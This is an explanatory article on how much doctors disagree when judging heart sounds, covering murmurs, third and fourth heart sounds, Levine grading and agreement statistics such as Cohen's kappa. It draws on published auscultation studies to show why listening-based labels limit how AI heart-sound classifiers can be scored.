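# Disagreement between listeners in cardiac auscultation and the limit it sets on testing AI heart-sound classifiers

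## Heart sounds, labels and how agreement is measured

Cardiac auscultation is the practice of listening to the heart, usually through a stethoscope, for signs of disease. It is quick and cheap, but the doctor has to judge whether the heart sounds normal or has an extra sound, most often a murmur. A murmur is a longer sound that turbulent blood flow makes between the normal heart sounds. Doctors who listen to the same heart often disagree. Their disagreement also matters to engineers, because many AI classifiers make the same judgement from a phonocardiogram (a recording of heart sounds that can be played back or read as a trace), and developers often train and score these classifiers on labels that doctors supplied by listening.

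Suppose two cardiologists listen to the same ten-second recording of a child's heart, and only one hears a faint murmur. The people who built the dataset asked only that cardiologist, so the label is "murmur present". If a classifier then outputs "murmur absent", the scoring program counts an error, even though a qualified cardiologist gave the same answer. This example is invented, but a similar case occurred in the PhysioNet Challenge 2022, a public competition in heart-sound classification. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, which describes the entry that won first prize for murmur detection, shows a slightly noisy recording that the clinician had marked "unknown" and the algorithm classified, with high confidence, as free of murmur. This counts as a mistake, but we can't tell from the label whether the algorithm handled the noise better than the clinician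 did or was overconfident.

### Heart sounds and murmurs

In each heartbeat, the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, contract and push blood out during systole, then relax and refill during diastole. The first heart sound, S1, comes at the start of systole, when the mitral and tricuspid valves close. The second, S2, comes at the start of diastole, when the aortic and pulmonary valves close. S2 has two parts, one from each valve, and breathing in can separate them enough for a listener to hear both.

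Doctors listen at four standard positions, named after the heart valves. *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* (Oliveira, Renna and colleagues, 2022) places the aortic position in the second space between the ribs, at the right edge of the breastbone, and the pulmonary position opposite it on the left. The tricuspid position is at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The mitral position is in the fifth space between the ribs, in line with the middle of the collarbone, over the tip of the heart. A murmur can be easy to hear at one position and faint at another, so a patient's label may differ from the label for a single recording.

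A systolic murmur falls between S1 and S2. Aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve, produces a harsh murmur that swells and fades, and mitral regurgitation, a leak back through the mitral valve, produces one that is loudest over the tip of the heart. Diastolic murmurs fall between S2 and the next S1, and are fainter and harder to hear. They can come from a leaking aortic valve or a narrowed mitral valve. Oliveira and colleagues recorded the CirCor collection mostly from children in north-east Brazil, and 294 of its 305 patients with a murmur had only a systolic one. *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds* (Waaler, Melbye and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from 2,124 adults in the Tromsø study, a Norwegian population survey, and the annotators heard a diastolic murmur in only nine. Thirteen participants had a narrowed mitral valve, and the annotators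 did not hear the expected diastolic murmur in any of them.

Many murmurs are innocent, meaning that they come from normal blood flow in a healthy heart. For *Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease*, Finnish researchers used recordings from patients who were mostly children. Echocardiography (ultrasound imaging of the heart, the usual reference test for valve disease) was normal in 853 of the patients, and 339 of those had a murmur. The proportion of murmurs that count as innocent also depends on how disease is defined. In the Tromsø recordings, 45.8% of the clearer murmurs were innocent if disease meant any valve narrowing but only moderate or severe leaks. When Waaler and colleagues counted mild leaks too, the figure dropped to 26.9%.

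The heart can also make extra sounds that are too short to be murmurs. The third heart sound, S3, is a low thud in mid-diastole, when the rapid filling of the ventricle ends abruptly. The fourth, S4, comes at the end of diastole, just before S1. When either is a sign of disease, doctors call the resulting triple rhythm a gallop. Ramani and Weber (2017), in *Detecting the gallop*, say S3 is often normal in children and young adults but usually a sign of disease after 40. The nineteenth-century physician Pierre Potain, whom they quote, thought it "hardly a sound" and more a matter of touch. S3 is easy to miss because its pitch is only 20 to 70 Hz, breathing or room noise can mask it, and it carries to only a small area of the chest.

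Signal processing can make S3 even harder to find. In *Improving AI-Based Canine Heart Disease Diagnosis with Expert-Consensus Auscultation Labeling*, Bisgin, Strube and colleagues (2025), who were looking for murmurs in dogs, filtered out frequencies below 50 Hz before classification. That is reasonable for murmurs, but the same filter would weaken or remove much of an S3 in a human recording.

### The Levine grades

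Doctors grade the loudness of a murmur from 1 to 6 on a scale named after the American cardiologist Samuel Levine. According to *Samuel A. Levine and the history of grading systolic murmurs* (Silverman and Wooley, 2008), physicians had argued since the nineteenth century over which systolic murmurs meant disease. Freeman and Levine took up the question in 1933 with a study of 1,000 "noncardiac" people and found a systolic murmur of grade 1 or 2 in about 20% of them.

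The wording has changed since. Current teaching, as in the MSD Manual's *Systolic Heart Murmur Intensity*, defines grade 4 by a thrill, a buzzing that the doctor feels with a hand on the chest. Levine's own grade 4 did not require a thrill, according to *Samuel A. Levine*, a page on the medical-education site LITFL.

| Grade | Levine, 1933 | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faint, audible only after a few seconds | Barely audible |
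| 2 | Faint, audible at once | Soft but easy to hear |
| 3 | Moderately loud | Loud, no thrill |
| 4 | Loud | Loud, with a thrill |
| 5 | Very loud, audible with only the stethoscope's edge on the skin | Loud, audible with minimal contact |
| 6 | Loudest possible, audible with the stethoscope just off the skin | Loud, audible with no contact |

On the current wording, nobody can assign grades 4 to 6 from a recording. A microphone does not pick up what a hand would feel, and a listener with headphones cannot lift the stethoscope off the chest to check whether the murmur is still audible. On Levine's wording, a listener could conceivably assign grade 4, though "loud" means little when the volume can be turned up. Datasets handle this differently. Oliveira and colleagues graded everything from grade 3 upwards as grade 3. They also assigned grade 1 by default when a patient lacked recordings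 from some of the four positions, so a low grade in their data can reflect a missing file. Waaler and colleagues kept the grades up to 6 but used those above 3 only for increasing loudness. Grade 3 therefore means different things in different datasets and at the bedside.

### What a label records

A label on a heart recording can refer to what a listener heard, what is audible in the recording, or what condition the patient has. People often call all three "ground truth", which causes much of the confusion about classifier scores.

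A listening label, such as "murmur present", records what one listener heard on one occasion. According to the account of the prize-winning algorithm, the label depends on the annotator's skill, hearing and headphones. It also depends on where the person listened. A doctor at the bedside can move the stethoscope, ask the patient to roll over and listen for as long as needed. If the dataset then pairs that doctor's label with a ten-second clip, the clip may not contain the murmur the doctor heard.

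What is audible in the clip is a separate question, and researchers can only estimate the answer through more listening. In *Interrater and intrarater agreement on heart murmurs* (Andersen and colleagues, 2023), three general practitioners and a cardiologist classified recordings from the Tromsø study with the help of spectrograms (pictures of the sound's frequencies over time), without seeing the echocardiography results. They discussed their disagreements and settled any that remained by majority vote. The resulting labels are better, but they still depend on listening. When the researchers classified their final 40 recordings again, two labels changed, one from normal to faint systolic murmur.

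A disease label gives the patient's condition, as determined by echocardiography or a full clinical work-up. The 2022 competition had both kinds of label for the same patients, and *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were produced. A single cardiac physiologist marked murmurs by listening to the recordings and looking at the waveforms, but did not say whether a murmur was innocent. Other experts, who had the echocardiogram reports and the rest of the clinical notes, decided whether each patient's heart function was normal. The physiologist marked a murmur in 19.5% of cases, and the other experts found abnormal function in 48.2%.

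A gap that wide means the two labels measure different things. Reyna and colleagues designed their murmur score to measure how well an algorithm reproduces the annotator's decisions. A classifier with a perfect murmur score would match one physiologist's labels exactly, but might still be a poor test for heart disease.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test marks as positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it marks as negative. Both are measured against a reference that defines which cases are positive, and the choice of reference can change the result greatly. In the account of the prize-winning algorithm, the physiologist's murmur labels serve as a test for abnormal heart function, with "unknown" counted as positive. Their specificity was 88.9% but their sensitivity was 42.3%, so more than half of the patients with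 abnormal function had the label "murmur absent". Some of them probably had murmurs that the physiologist missed, but many heart conditions make no audible sound, so better listening would not have found those.

Most classifiers output a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the result counts as positive. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher number than a random negative case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Waaler and colleagues preferred it partly because they had too few patients with serious valve disease to set a threshold reliably.

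The AUC still has to be calculated against reference labels. The prize-winning murmur algorithm had an AUC of 0.947 against the physiologist's labels, excluding the "unknown" patients. When its developers combined its output with the patient's age and a few other facts to predict the disease label, the AUC was 0.691.

### Percent agreement and kappa

When neither of two listeners is the reference, the natural measure is percent agreement, the share of recordings that both label the same way. Agreement between different people is called inter-rater agreement, and agreement between one person's labels on two occasions is called intra-rater agreement. Neither measures accuracy, because the same wrong label given twice still counts as agreement.

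Percent agreement has a well-known weakness. If murmurs are rare, two people who say "no murmur" almost every time will agree almost every time, whether or not they are listening. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each listener called murmurs at random but at their own overall rate. If one listener calls a murmur in a fraction a of recordings and the other in a fraction b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals the agreement expected by chance.

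In a hypothetical set of 100 recordings, both listeners report a murmur in 10, each alone reports one in another 3, and neither reports one in 84. They agree on 94 recordings. Each reports 13 murmurs, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.13 × 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.774, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.73. In a second set of 100, murmurs are more common. Both listeners report one in 47 recordings, each alone reports one in another 3, and neither reports one in 47. They again agree on 94, but p_e is now 0.5 and kappa is 0.88.

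| | Murmurs rare | Murmurs common |
|---|---|---|
| Both call a murmur | 10 | 47 |
| One listener only | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
| Neither calls a murmur | 84 | 47 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement by chance | 77% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The listeners disagree about six recordings in each set. By chance, they would have disagreed about roughly 23 recordings in the set where murmurs are rare and 50 in the set where they are common. Their six disagreements are therefore about 26% of the number expected by chance in the first set and 12% in the second.

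One could argue that the lower kappa reflects a real difference in how well these listeners recognise murmurs. In the set where murmurs are rare, at least one listener reported a murmur in 16 recordings, and both did in only 10 of those. In the other set, both did in 47 of 53. If we treat the first listener as the reference and score the second like a classifier, the second's sensitivity is 77% in the set where murmurs are rare and 94% in the other.

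But kappa also moves when the listeners' ability does not. Suppose each of two listeners detects 90% of true murmurs and correctly passes 95% of normal recordings, and that their errors are independent. If half the recordings contain a murmur, the two will agree on about 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. If only a tenth contain one, agreement rises to about 90% and kappa falls to 0.56. These are the same two people with the same hearing, and the two measures move in opposite directions. (The errors of real listeners are unlikely to be independent, since a faint murmur is faint for everybody, and that would push both kappas up.)

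For more than two listeners, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It measures the share of listener pairs that agree on each recording, averaged over the recordings and corrected for chance using how often the group as a whole reports a murmur. *Interpretation of Heart and Lungs Sounds Acquired via Remote, Digital Auscultation* used it for seven physicians, who form 21 pairs. If five of the seven hear a murmur, 11 of the 21 pairs agree. The correction for chance has the same form as in Cohen's kappa, so Fleiss' kappa also depends on how common murmurs are. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that Bisgin and colleagues used in their study of dogs, does too.

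Kappas from samples with different murmur rates are therefore not directly comparable, even when the recordings come from the same place. On the full set of Tromsø recordings, Waaler and colleagues report 94.2% agreement between their two annotators and a kappa of 0.717, very near the example with rare murmurs. Andersen and colleagues selected 40 recordings from the same survey, aiming for an even mix, and ended up with 21 murmurs and 19 normal recordings. Equally skilled listeners would be expected to get a higher kappa on the 40 than on the full set, unless the murmurs in the smaller set happened to be harder to hear.

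## Studies in which several doctors examined the same patients

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to send several doctors, one after another, to the same patients and compare what they write down. Researchers have done this since the 1960s, usually with only a few examiners. Doctors agree fairly well on whether a child has a murmur, but on gallops or a murmur's loudness, they sometimes agree hardly more often than chance would predict.

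### The third and fourth heart sounds

In their heart failure study *Interobserver Agreement by Auscultation in the Presence of a Third Heart Sound* (1987), Ishmail, Wing and colleagues asked four trained observers to examine 81 hospital inpatients and report whether each had a third heart sound (S3). Agreement within the six possible pairs of observers ranged from 48% to 73% of patients. Kappa was between 0.40 and 0.50 at best and between 0.10 and 0.30 at worst.

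One pair of observers agreed on whether an S3 was present in only 48% of patients, slightly less than the 50% expected from two people tossing coins, yet no pair had a kappa below 0.10. Both figures can be true only if the two observers reported an S3 at very different rates. If "present" and "absent" were the only possible answers, a kappa of at least 0.10 means that the agreement expected by chance was no more than about 42%, which requires a gap of at least about 40 percentage points between their rates. For example, one might have heard an S3 in 70% of the patients and the other in 30%. Their disagreement was therefore not limited to a few borderline patients. Public heart-sound collections contain few gallop labels, but if someone had built a labelled collection from these patients, S3 would have been at least about twice as common with one observer's labels as with the other's.

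Lok and colleagues (1998), in *The Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement in Detecting the Gallop Sounds*, also checked the examiners' findings against a phonocardiogram of each patient. Two cardiologists, a general internist and five trainees in internal medicine examined 46 patients on the wards of a teaching hospital, 40 of whom had a heart diagnosis. The examiners knew nothing about the patients beforehand. Another cardiologist read the phonocardiograms without knowing the examiners' findings.

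| | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner heard it and the phonocardiogram showed it, as a share of all the times examiners heard it | 71% (range 50–88%) | 51% (range 24–100%) |
| Examiner did not hear it and the phonocardiogram did not show it, as a share of all the times examiners did not hear it | 64% (range 56–85%) | 82% (range 67–94%) |
| Kappa between examiners (95% confidence interval) | 0.18 (0.13–0.24) | 0.05 (0.01–0.09) |

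When an examiner reported an S4, the phonocardiogram showed one about half the time. It also showed an S3 in more than a third of the examinations in which the examiner reported none.

The ranges in the table imply that between 44% and 50% of the patients had an S3, provided that all eight examiners saw every patient, so rarity can't explain the low kappa for S3. One examiner's reports of S3 were right only 50% of the time, and S3 can't have been more common among all the patients than among those this examiner picked out. Another examiner's reports of no S3 were right 56% of the time, so at least 44% of the patients had one. If the examiners also reported S3 about half the time, a kappa of 0.18 means that two of them agreed on roughly 59% of patients.

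In other studies, kappas for S3 range from −0.17, which is worse than chance, to 0.84, according to the teaching page *S3*, which cites Stephen McGee's textbook on physical diagnosis. The page suggests that examiners disagree partly because they listen in different ways. S3 is easiest to hear over the tip of the heart, with the patient lying on the left side and the bell of the stethoscope (its cup-shaped side) resting lightly on the skin. A doctor who presses too hard stretches the skin under the bell, which then transmits higher-pitched sounds better and no longer picks up the S3. This could plausibly explain why one examiner hears the sound much more often than another. However, the four observers in the study by Ishmail and colleagues were trained, and the highest kappa between any two of them was only 0.50.

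### Whether experience helps

Lok and colleagues saw no trend with experience in either accuracy or agreement. Gregory Marcus, Andrew Michaels and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) came to the opposite conclusion about S3 in *Physician experience related to accurate identification of third heart sound* (2006). They enrolled 90 patients aged 24 to 91 who were about to have a planned catheter examination of the left side of the heart. The listeners were interns, internal medicine residents, cardiology fellows (doctors training as cardiologists) and attending cardiologists (fully qualified specialists). A computerised phonocardiogram detected an S3 in 23% of the patients. Attendings and fellows agreed most with the phonocardiogram, and interns showed no significant agreement with it.

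*Relationship between accurate auscultation of the fourth heart sound* (2009) reports a later, similar study of S4, in which one doctor from each of the four levels listened to each of 100 patients. Only the attendings agreed significantly with the computerised analysis, with an AUC of 0.60. For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an attending was only 20 percentage points more likely to report an S4 when the computer had detected one than when it had not. The researchers call this "moderate diagnostic accuracy", which seems too favourable.

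The UCSF findings are the better guide to whether experience matters, because the study by Lok and colleagues was poorly suited to detecting a trend. It had only two cardiologists, and the phonocardiogram confirmed anywhere from 24% to 100% of an examiner's S4 reports. With differences that large, a study with two or three people at each level could easily miss a real advantage for the more senior ones. *Natriuretic Peptide and Clinical Evaluation in the Diagnosis of Heart Failure* is consistent with the UCSF findings. It cites earlier work in which interns and residents agreed poorly with phonocardiograms, and other work in which the staff of heart-failure clinics agreed reasonably well about S3.

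But the cardiologists' advantage is modest, because an AUC of 0.60 is still much closer to guessing than to certainty. An intern's opinion about a gallop may be almost useless as a label. Practice during a study doesn't seem to help, since Ishmail and colleagues found no sign that their observers agreed more as the work went on.

### The phonocardiogram as a reference

All these accuracy figures depend on the phonocardiogram being right, and in the study by Lok and colleagues a cardiologist had to interpret it. An S3 appears on the trace as a small, low-frequency wave, so the cardiologist had to decide whether a given ripple was a heart sound or noise. The cardiologist didn't know the examiners' findings and so couldn't be influenced by them, but a second cardiologist might still have read the traces differently. Some of the examiners' apparent errors may therefore have been the cardiologist's.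 This problem doesn't affect the kappas of 0.18 and 0.05, because they compare the examiners only with each other.

The UCSF researchers used a computer analysis, which applies the same rule to every trace, but somebody still had to choose that rule. UCSF also states that phonocardiography identified S3 better than any group of doctors. Where the phonocardiogram is itself the reference, this is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

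A fairer test compares the doctors and the computer with measures that don't depend on sound. The UCSF researchers measured the pressure in the left ventricle at the end of filling, the strength of its contraction, and the blood level of BNP, a hormone that heart cells release when stretched. Patients with an S3 generally had higher pressure, weaker contraction and more BNP, and the more experienced doctors' findings matched these measures more closely. In the S4 study, the computer distinguished patients with high filling pressure from the rest better than any group of doctors did, but S4 had a sensitivity of only 39% for abnormal BNP and 46% for abnormal pressure.

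These results suggest that the computer detects something real about the heart, but they can't confirm individual readings, because a patient can have an S3 with normal pressure or high pressure without an S3. The medical-device company Inovise also helped fund the UCSF study of S3 through an unrestricted educational grant.

### Murmurs in adults

Many papers on murmurs cite older studies as evidence that cardiologists disagree at the bedside, but some of those studies did not take place at the bedside. In *Interrater and intrarater agreement on heart murmurs*, Andersen and colleagues compare their results with those of *A study of physician variation in heart sound interpretation* (Dobrow, Calatayud and colleagues, 1964). They describe it as a study in which five cardiologists examined 100 patients, with 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. However, Choudhry and Etchells (1999), in *Does This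 Patient Have Aortic Regurgitation?*, list it as a study in which the cardiologists listened to tapes, and give its results for diastolic murmurs as 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

The mix-up may have affected other summaries too. *Does This Patient Have an Abnormal Systolic Murmur?* (Etchells, Bell and Robb, 1997), a review, gives a kappa of 0.30 to 0.48 "in the clinical setting". The upper figure matches the one Andersen and colleagues took from the 1964 study. If it comes from those tapes, the best estimate for doctors who examined patients is closer to 0.30.

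The bedside agreement figures that Choudhry and Etchells found for diastolic murmurs come from Raftery and Holland's 1967 study of 32 patients. Two cardiologists agreed on 94% of the patients, and three doctors who were not cardiologists agreed on 78%. The cardiologists disagreed about two patients, but the 94% is hard to interpret without a kappa. If each cardiologist heard one murmur that the other did not, and neither heard any others, kappa would be slightly below zero. That case is extreme, but diastolic murmurs can be rare. In one study that Choudhry and Etchells cite, only 1% of elderly nursing-home residents without symptoms had one.

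Doctors can also agree that there is a murmur but disagree about what it sounds like. Parras, Escalante and Lange (2015), in *La capacidad diagnóstica del examen físico en la estenosis valvular aórtica*, studied 100 outpatients in Argentina whose doctors had referred them for echocardiography after hearing a systolic murmur over the aortic valve. Two cardiologists examined each patient independently and filled in a standard form. Kappa was 0.82 for whether the murmur lasted throughout systole, 0.25 for whether it swelled and then faded, and 0.03 for its loudness, graded on the Levine scale.

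That last figure is surprising, because a murmur of grade 3 or more was also one of the study's best signs of severe aortic stenosis, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 63%. If both cardiologists had been that accurate and had made their errors independently, the kappa for grade 3 or more would have been about 0.23. So at least one of them was probably less accurate than those figures suggest. Parras and colleagues warn that other observers would be very unlikely to grade a murmur's loudness as they did. A Levine grade from one cardiologist is therefore a weak label, even when the cardiologist examines the patient in person.

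Choudhry and Etchells describe a 1981 study in which five examiners measured the loudness of murmurs instead of grading it. They slid paper disks, each half a millimetre thick, between the stethoscope and the chest until they could no longer hear the murmur. A murmur that disappeared after three disks counted as a 1.5 mm murmur. The examiners agreed 92% of the time. The study had only 25 patients, and percent agreement isn't comparable with kappa, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement about loudness comes from the grading scale, which depends on each listener's opinion of what is loud.

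### Murmurs in schoolchildren

The largest of these studies is *Cardiac Auscultatory Skills of Academic Family Physicians* (Discigil, Aydogdu and colleagues, 2010). The researchers chose children at random from seven primary schools in Aydin, Turkey, and 715 took part. Each child was examined by one of three family physicians, all of whom trained other doctors. A paediatric cardiologist later examined the same child without seeing the first report.

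| Family physician | Cardiologist: normal | Cardiologist: innocent murmur | Cardiologist: pathological murmur | Cardiologist: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 383 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent murmur | 32 | 191 | 5 | 0 |
| Pathological murmur | 8 | 26 | 19 | 1 |
| Undecided | 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Discigil and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.68, which combines agreement on whether a child had any murmur with agreement on whether the murmur was pathological. With the 15 children about whom one of the doctors was undecided left out, the doctors agreed on whether there was a murmur in 89% of the children, with a kappa of 0.77. They agreed on whether there was a pathological murmur in 94%, but kappa was only 0.47. Kappa was lower partly because pathological murmurs were rare, but the doctors also disagreed about which murmurs were pathological. The cardiologist confirmed only 19 (35%)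 of the 54 murmurs that the family physicians called pathological.

The family physicians' result looks poor mainly because most of the children were healthy. They raised a false alarm in about 5% of the children whom the cardiologist considered free of any pathological murmur, but there were so many of these children that the false alarms outnumbered the confirmed cases. Discigil and colleagues think the family physicians were being cautious, which makes sense for doctors who decide whom to refer.

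The cardiologist also made mistakes. Of the 25 children whose murmurs the cardiologist called pathological, 21 had an echocardiogram, which showed structural heart disease in 14 and none in the other seven. The family physician had called the murmur innocent in five of those seven. These five were the only children whose murmurs the family physician called innocent and the cardiologist called pathological, so the family physician was right in every disagreement of this kind. Scoring the family physicians against the cardiologist would still count all five as missed pathological murmurs, and a classifier that gave the same answers would also be marked wrong.

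We can't tell from the study who was more accurate overall, because the children whom the cardiologist cleared did not have echocardiography. They include the 34 whom only the family physician flagged. The family physician may have been right about some of them, and both doctors may have missed disease in other children.

### Differences between a bedside examination and a recording

Choudhry and Etchells describe how a doctor at the bedside can change the sound of a patient's heart. The murmur of a leaking aortic valve may become clearer when the patient sits up, leans forward, breathes out and holds their breath. The rumble of a narrowed mitral valve is easiest to hear just after exercise, with the patient lying on the left side. A doctor who is unsure about a faint murmur can also inflate blood-pressure cuffs on both arms for 20 seconds, which makes murmurs from leaks on the left side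 of the heart louder.

The same listener can label a patient's heart sounds differently at the bedside and from a recording. Andersen and colleagues cite a study in which one cardiologist classified heart sounds both face to face and from tape, with a kappa of 0.58 between the two sets of labels. Some of the disagreement must come from the cardiologist's inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

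Real wards also make listening harder. Choudhry and Etchells list noise, fatigue, haste, breathlessness and a fast heartbeat among the things that can hide a diastolic murmur. Detection can be worse in routine care than in any of the planned studies. *Clinical Context and Detection of the Murmur of Advanced Aortic Stenosis* (2018) looked back at 418 encounters between clinicians and 95 patients in the year before an echocardiogram showed moderate-to-severe aortic stenosis. Only 39% of the clinicians had identified the murmur. We can't tell how many of the others listened and heard nothing, didn't listen, or heard the murmur but didn't write it down. A dataset that takes its labels from ordinary medical notes would label all three cases "no murmur".

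Two doctors can disagree at the bedside and both be right, because the sound itself can change between examinations. Up to 9% of patients with end-stage kidney disease have a diastolic murmur, according to Choudhry and Etchells, and it typically disappears once treatment removes the excess fluid. A doctor who listens before treatment may therefore hear a murmur that is gone when another doctor listens afterwards. This is a particular concern with heart failure, where treatment also aims to lower the pressures that produce an S3. Ishmail and colleagues found that the time between examinations did not seem to affect agreement, so changes in the patients are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in that study.

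Differences in equipment and technique are harder to separate from differences in hearing. If two doctors use different stethoscopes, or only one turns the patient on to the left side, a bedside study counts any resulting difference in their findings as disagreement between listeners. A study of how far to trust a label from one doctor's examination should include this variation, because it affects the label too. Testing how well doctors recognise a murmur that reaches their ears requires playing them all the same recording.

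The small number of doctors is a more serious limit. Parras and colleagues had two, and in the Turkish schools one cardiologist gave all the second opinions. Examining more patients gives a more precise estimate of how often those doctors disagree, but little information about how often others would. Adding many more doctors is difficult because few sick patients would tolerate having thirty of them listen to their chest in turn.

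## Studies in which many listeners judged the same recordings

Any number of doctors can listen to the same recording repeatedly and hear exactly the same heartbeats. Much like a classifier, they have only a short sound file to judge from. If they also use the same headphones, their disagreements must come from the doctors themselves. Kappa values between listeners in these studies still range from 0.01 to 0.81.

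### Thirty-four listeners and forty recordings

For *Interrater and intrarater agreement on heart murmurs*, Andersen and colleagues played heart-sound recordings to 17 general practitioners (GPs), nine cardiologists and eight final-year medical students from Norway and the Netherlands. The recordings came from the Tromsø survey, in which participants sat still and were recorded for ten seconds at each of the four standard positions, using a microphone inside the cut-off tube of an ordinary stethoscope.

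The researchers first built a reference from 800 recordings of 200 people, in three steps. Three GPs and a cardiologist each classified the first 400 recordings and discussed every disagreement. Two of the GPs, one still in training and one with two years of cardiology training, then classified all 800 separately. They took the recordings on which they differed to the other two physicians, a professor of general practice and a professor of cardiology, for a joint decision.

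The 40 recordings came from these 800, and the researchers replaced a few that were technically very poor. Of the 21 murmurs in the final set, four were diastolic, eight were faint and systolic (grade 1 or 2), and nine were distinct and systolic (grade 3 or more).

The listeners took part in groups of three or four, wore identical wireless headphones and could not talk to each other. They classified all 40 recordings, took a break of five to ten minutes, and then classified them again in a different order. This took about an hour, including the break. Two listeners' answers from the first session were lost to technical errors, so the consistency figures cover 32 people. The table gives the results for the simplest question, whether there was any murmur.

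| | GPs | Cardiologists | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between listeners (95% confidence interval) | 0.46 (0.34–0.59) | 0.58 (0.48–0.68) | 0.47 (0.32–0.61) |
| Same answer in both sessions, average | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| Kappa between a listener's two sessions, median (range) | 0.65 (0.09–0.86) | 0.69 (0.43–0.80) | 0.61 (0.41–0.85) |
| Same answer as the reference, average | 81% | 84% | 79% |
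| Kappa with the reference, median (range) | 0.65 (0.29–0.90) | 0.69 (0.29–0.89) | 0.51 (0.36–0.85) |

The kappas between listeners can be converted into minimum percentages of agreement. For a yes-or-no question, the agreement expected by chance in Fleiss' kappa is at least 50%, so a kappa of 0.58 means that two cardiologists agreed, on average, on at least 79% of the recordings. For two GPs or two students, the figure is at least 73%.

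The ranges are more worrying than the averages. The GP who agreed best with the reference had a kappa of 0.90, about the same as the best cardiologist, and the lowest kappa in both groups was 0.29. Someone who hires a single cardiologist to label a dataset could get one from either end of that range. The study included nine cardiologists and recruited its listeners through personal networks, so the true range among cardiologists could well be wider.

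Agreement with the reference isn't quite the same as accuracy, because the reference also came from listening. But the people who made it seem to have been more consistent than individual listeners. When they reviewed the final 40 recordings, they changed two labels, only one of which (2.5% of the set) concerned whether a murmur was present, while the average listener changed 17% of their answers.

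### When listeners disagree with themselves

Averaged over all the listeners, answers in the two sessions matched on 83% of recordings, with a median kappa of 0.64. The 17% that did not match limits how much of the disagreement between doctors can come from real differences between them. The least consistent listener, a GP, had a kappa of 0.09, close to what two unrelated sets of answers would give.

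Suppose that one listener calls a murmur in a certain faint recording with probability p each time they hear it, and a second listener does so with probability q. The chance that they disagree can be split into two parts:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average of how often each listener would disagree with themselves, since the first listener gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p) and the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Only the last part, (p − q)², comes from a difference between the two listeners. For example, if p and q are both 0.7, the listeners are identical but will still disagree with each other 42% of the time, as often as each disagrees with themselves.

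The same split holds on average across many recordings and pairs of listeners. The cardiologists disagreed with themselves on 16% of the recordings and with each other on at most 21%, so at least three quarters of the disagreement between them came from individual inconsistency. The share was at least 70% for GPs and about 64% for students. These shares are rough because the groups were small. The cardiologists' share could be as low as about 62% if their true kappa were at the bottom of its confidence interval.

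The calculation also assumes that nobody remembered their first answer. The sessions were only a few minutes apart, so some listeners may have recognised a recording and repeated their answer. If so, they would be less consistent on another day, and the shares would be higher. Fatigue or practice could have the opposite effect by changing how people listened in the second session.

Labels from a single annotator can also be inconsistent. If one of these cardiologists had labelled 1,000 similar recordings and then labelled them again an hour later, about 160 of the labels would have changed. Nobody would notice this in a dataset that records each answer once.

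Inconsistency explains less of the disagreement with the reference. When a listener changes an answer, one of the two answers matches the reference and the other doesn't, so a listener who changes 17% of answers will disagree with the reference on 8.5% of recordings for that reason alone. The listeners disagreed with it on 19%. If they did about equally well in both sessions, they gave the same answer twice and still contradicted the reference on roughly 10% of the recordings. Some of these will be repeated mistakes, such as never recognising a type of murmur. In others, the reference may be wrong.

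Individual listeners who were more consistent also tended to agree more with the reference, with a correlation of 0.61. Some correlation is inevitable, because a listener who often changes their answers can't closely match a fixed reference. The result still suggests that annotators could be tested easily by including some repeated recordings in their work. This would identify unreliable listeners, but a listener who passes may still be making the same mistakes every time.

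### Loudness, experience and specialty

Andersen and colleagues also examined what made an answer more likely to match the reference, using a stricter question that required listeners to say whether a murmur was systolic or diastolic. The odds of a match were 2.41 times as high for distinct murmurs as for faint ones (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 3.58). For example, if 65% of answers matched the reference for faint murmurs, about 82% would match for distinct ones.

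More than five years in practice multiplied the odds of a match by 2.19. Cardiologists had 2.53 times the students' odds, separate from the effect of experience. GPs had only 1.22 times the students' odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The benefit of experience is more consistent with the UCSF findings on gallops than with the common complaint that doctors' listening skills fade after training. But the study compared older doctors with younger ones instead of following the same doctors over time. As the researchers point out, the older doctors may have been taught better, because medical schools took auscultation more seriously when they trained. In that case, today's young doctors won't necessarily catch up, and future annotators may be less skilled as older doctors retire.

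### What the listeners had to decide

Agreement tends to fall as the question gets more specific. When Andersen's listeners had to place the murmur in systole or diastole, their average agreement with the reference dropped from 81% to 75%. So in about 6% of recordings, they rightly heard a murmur but put it in the wrong part of the heartbeat. The figure was 11% for students and 3% for cardiologists.

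In *Interpretation of Heart and Lungs Sounds Acquired via Remote, Digital Auscultation*, seven internal medicine specialists, each with more than five years' experience, answered several questions about the same 70 heart recordings. Nurses had made the recordings at the aortic position in patients whom an Israeli hospital was treating at home. Fleiss' kappa was 0.469 for whether there was a murmur, 0.328 for whether the rhythm was irregular and 0.304 for whether the recording was normal or pathological.

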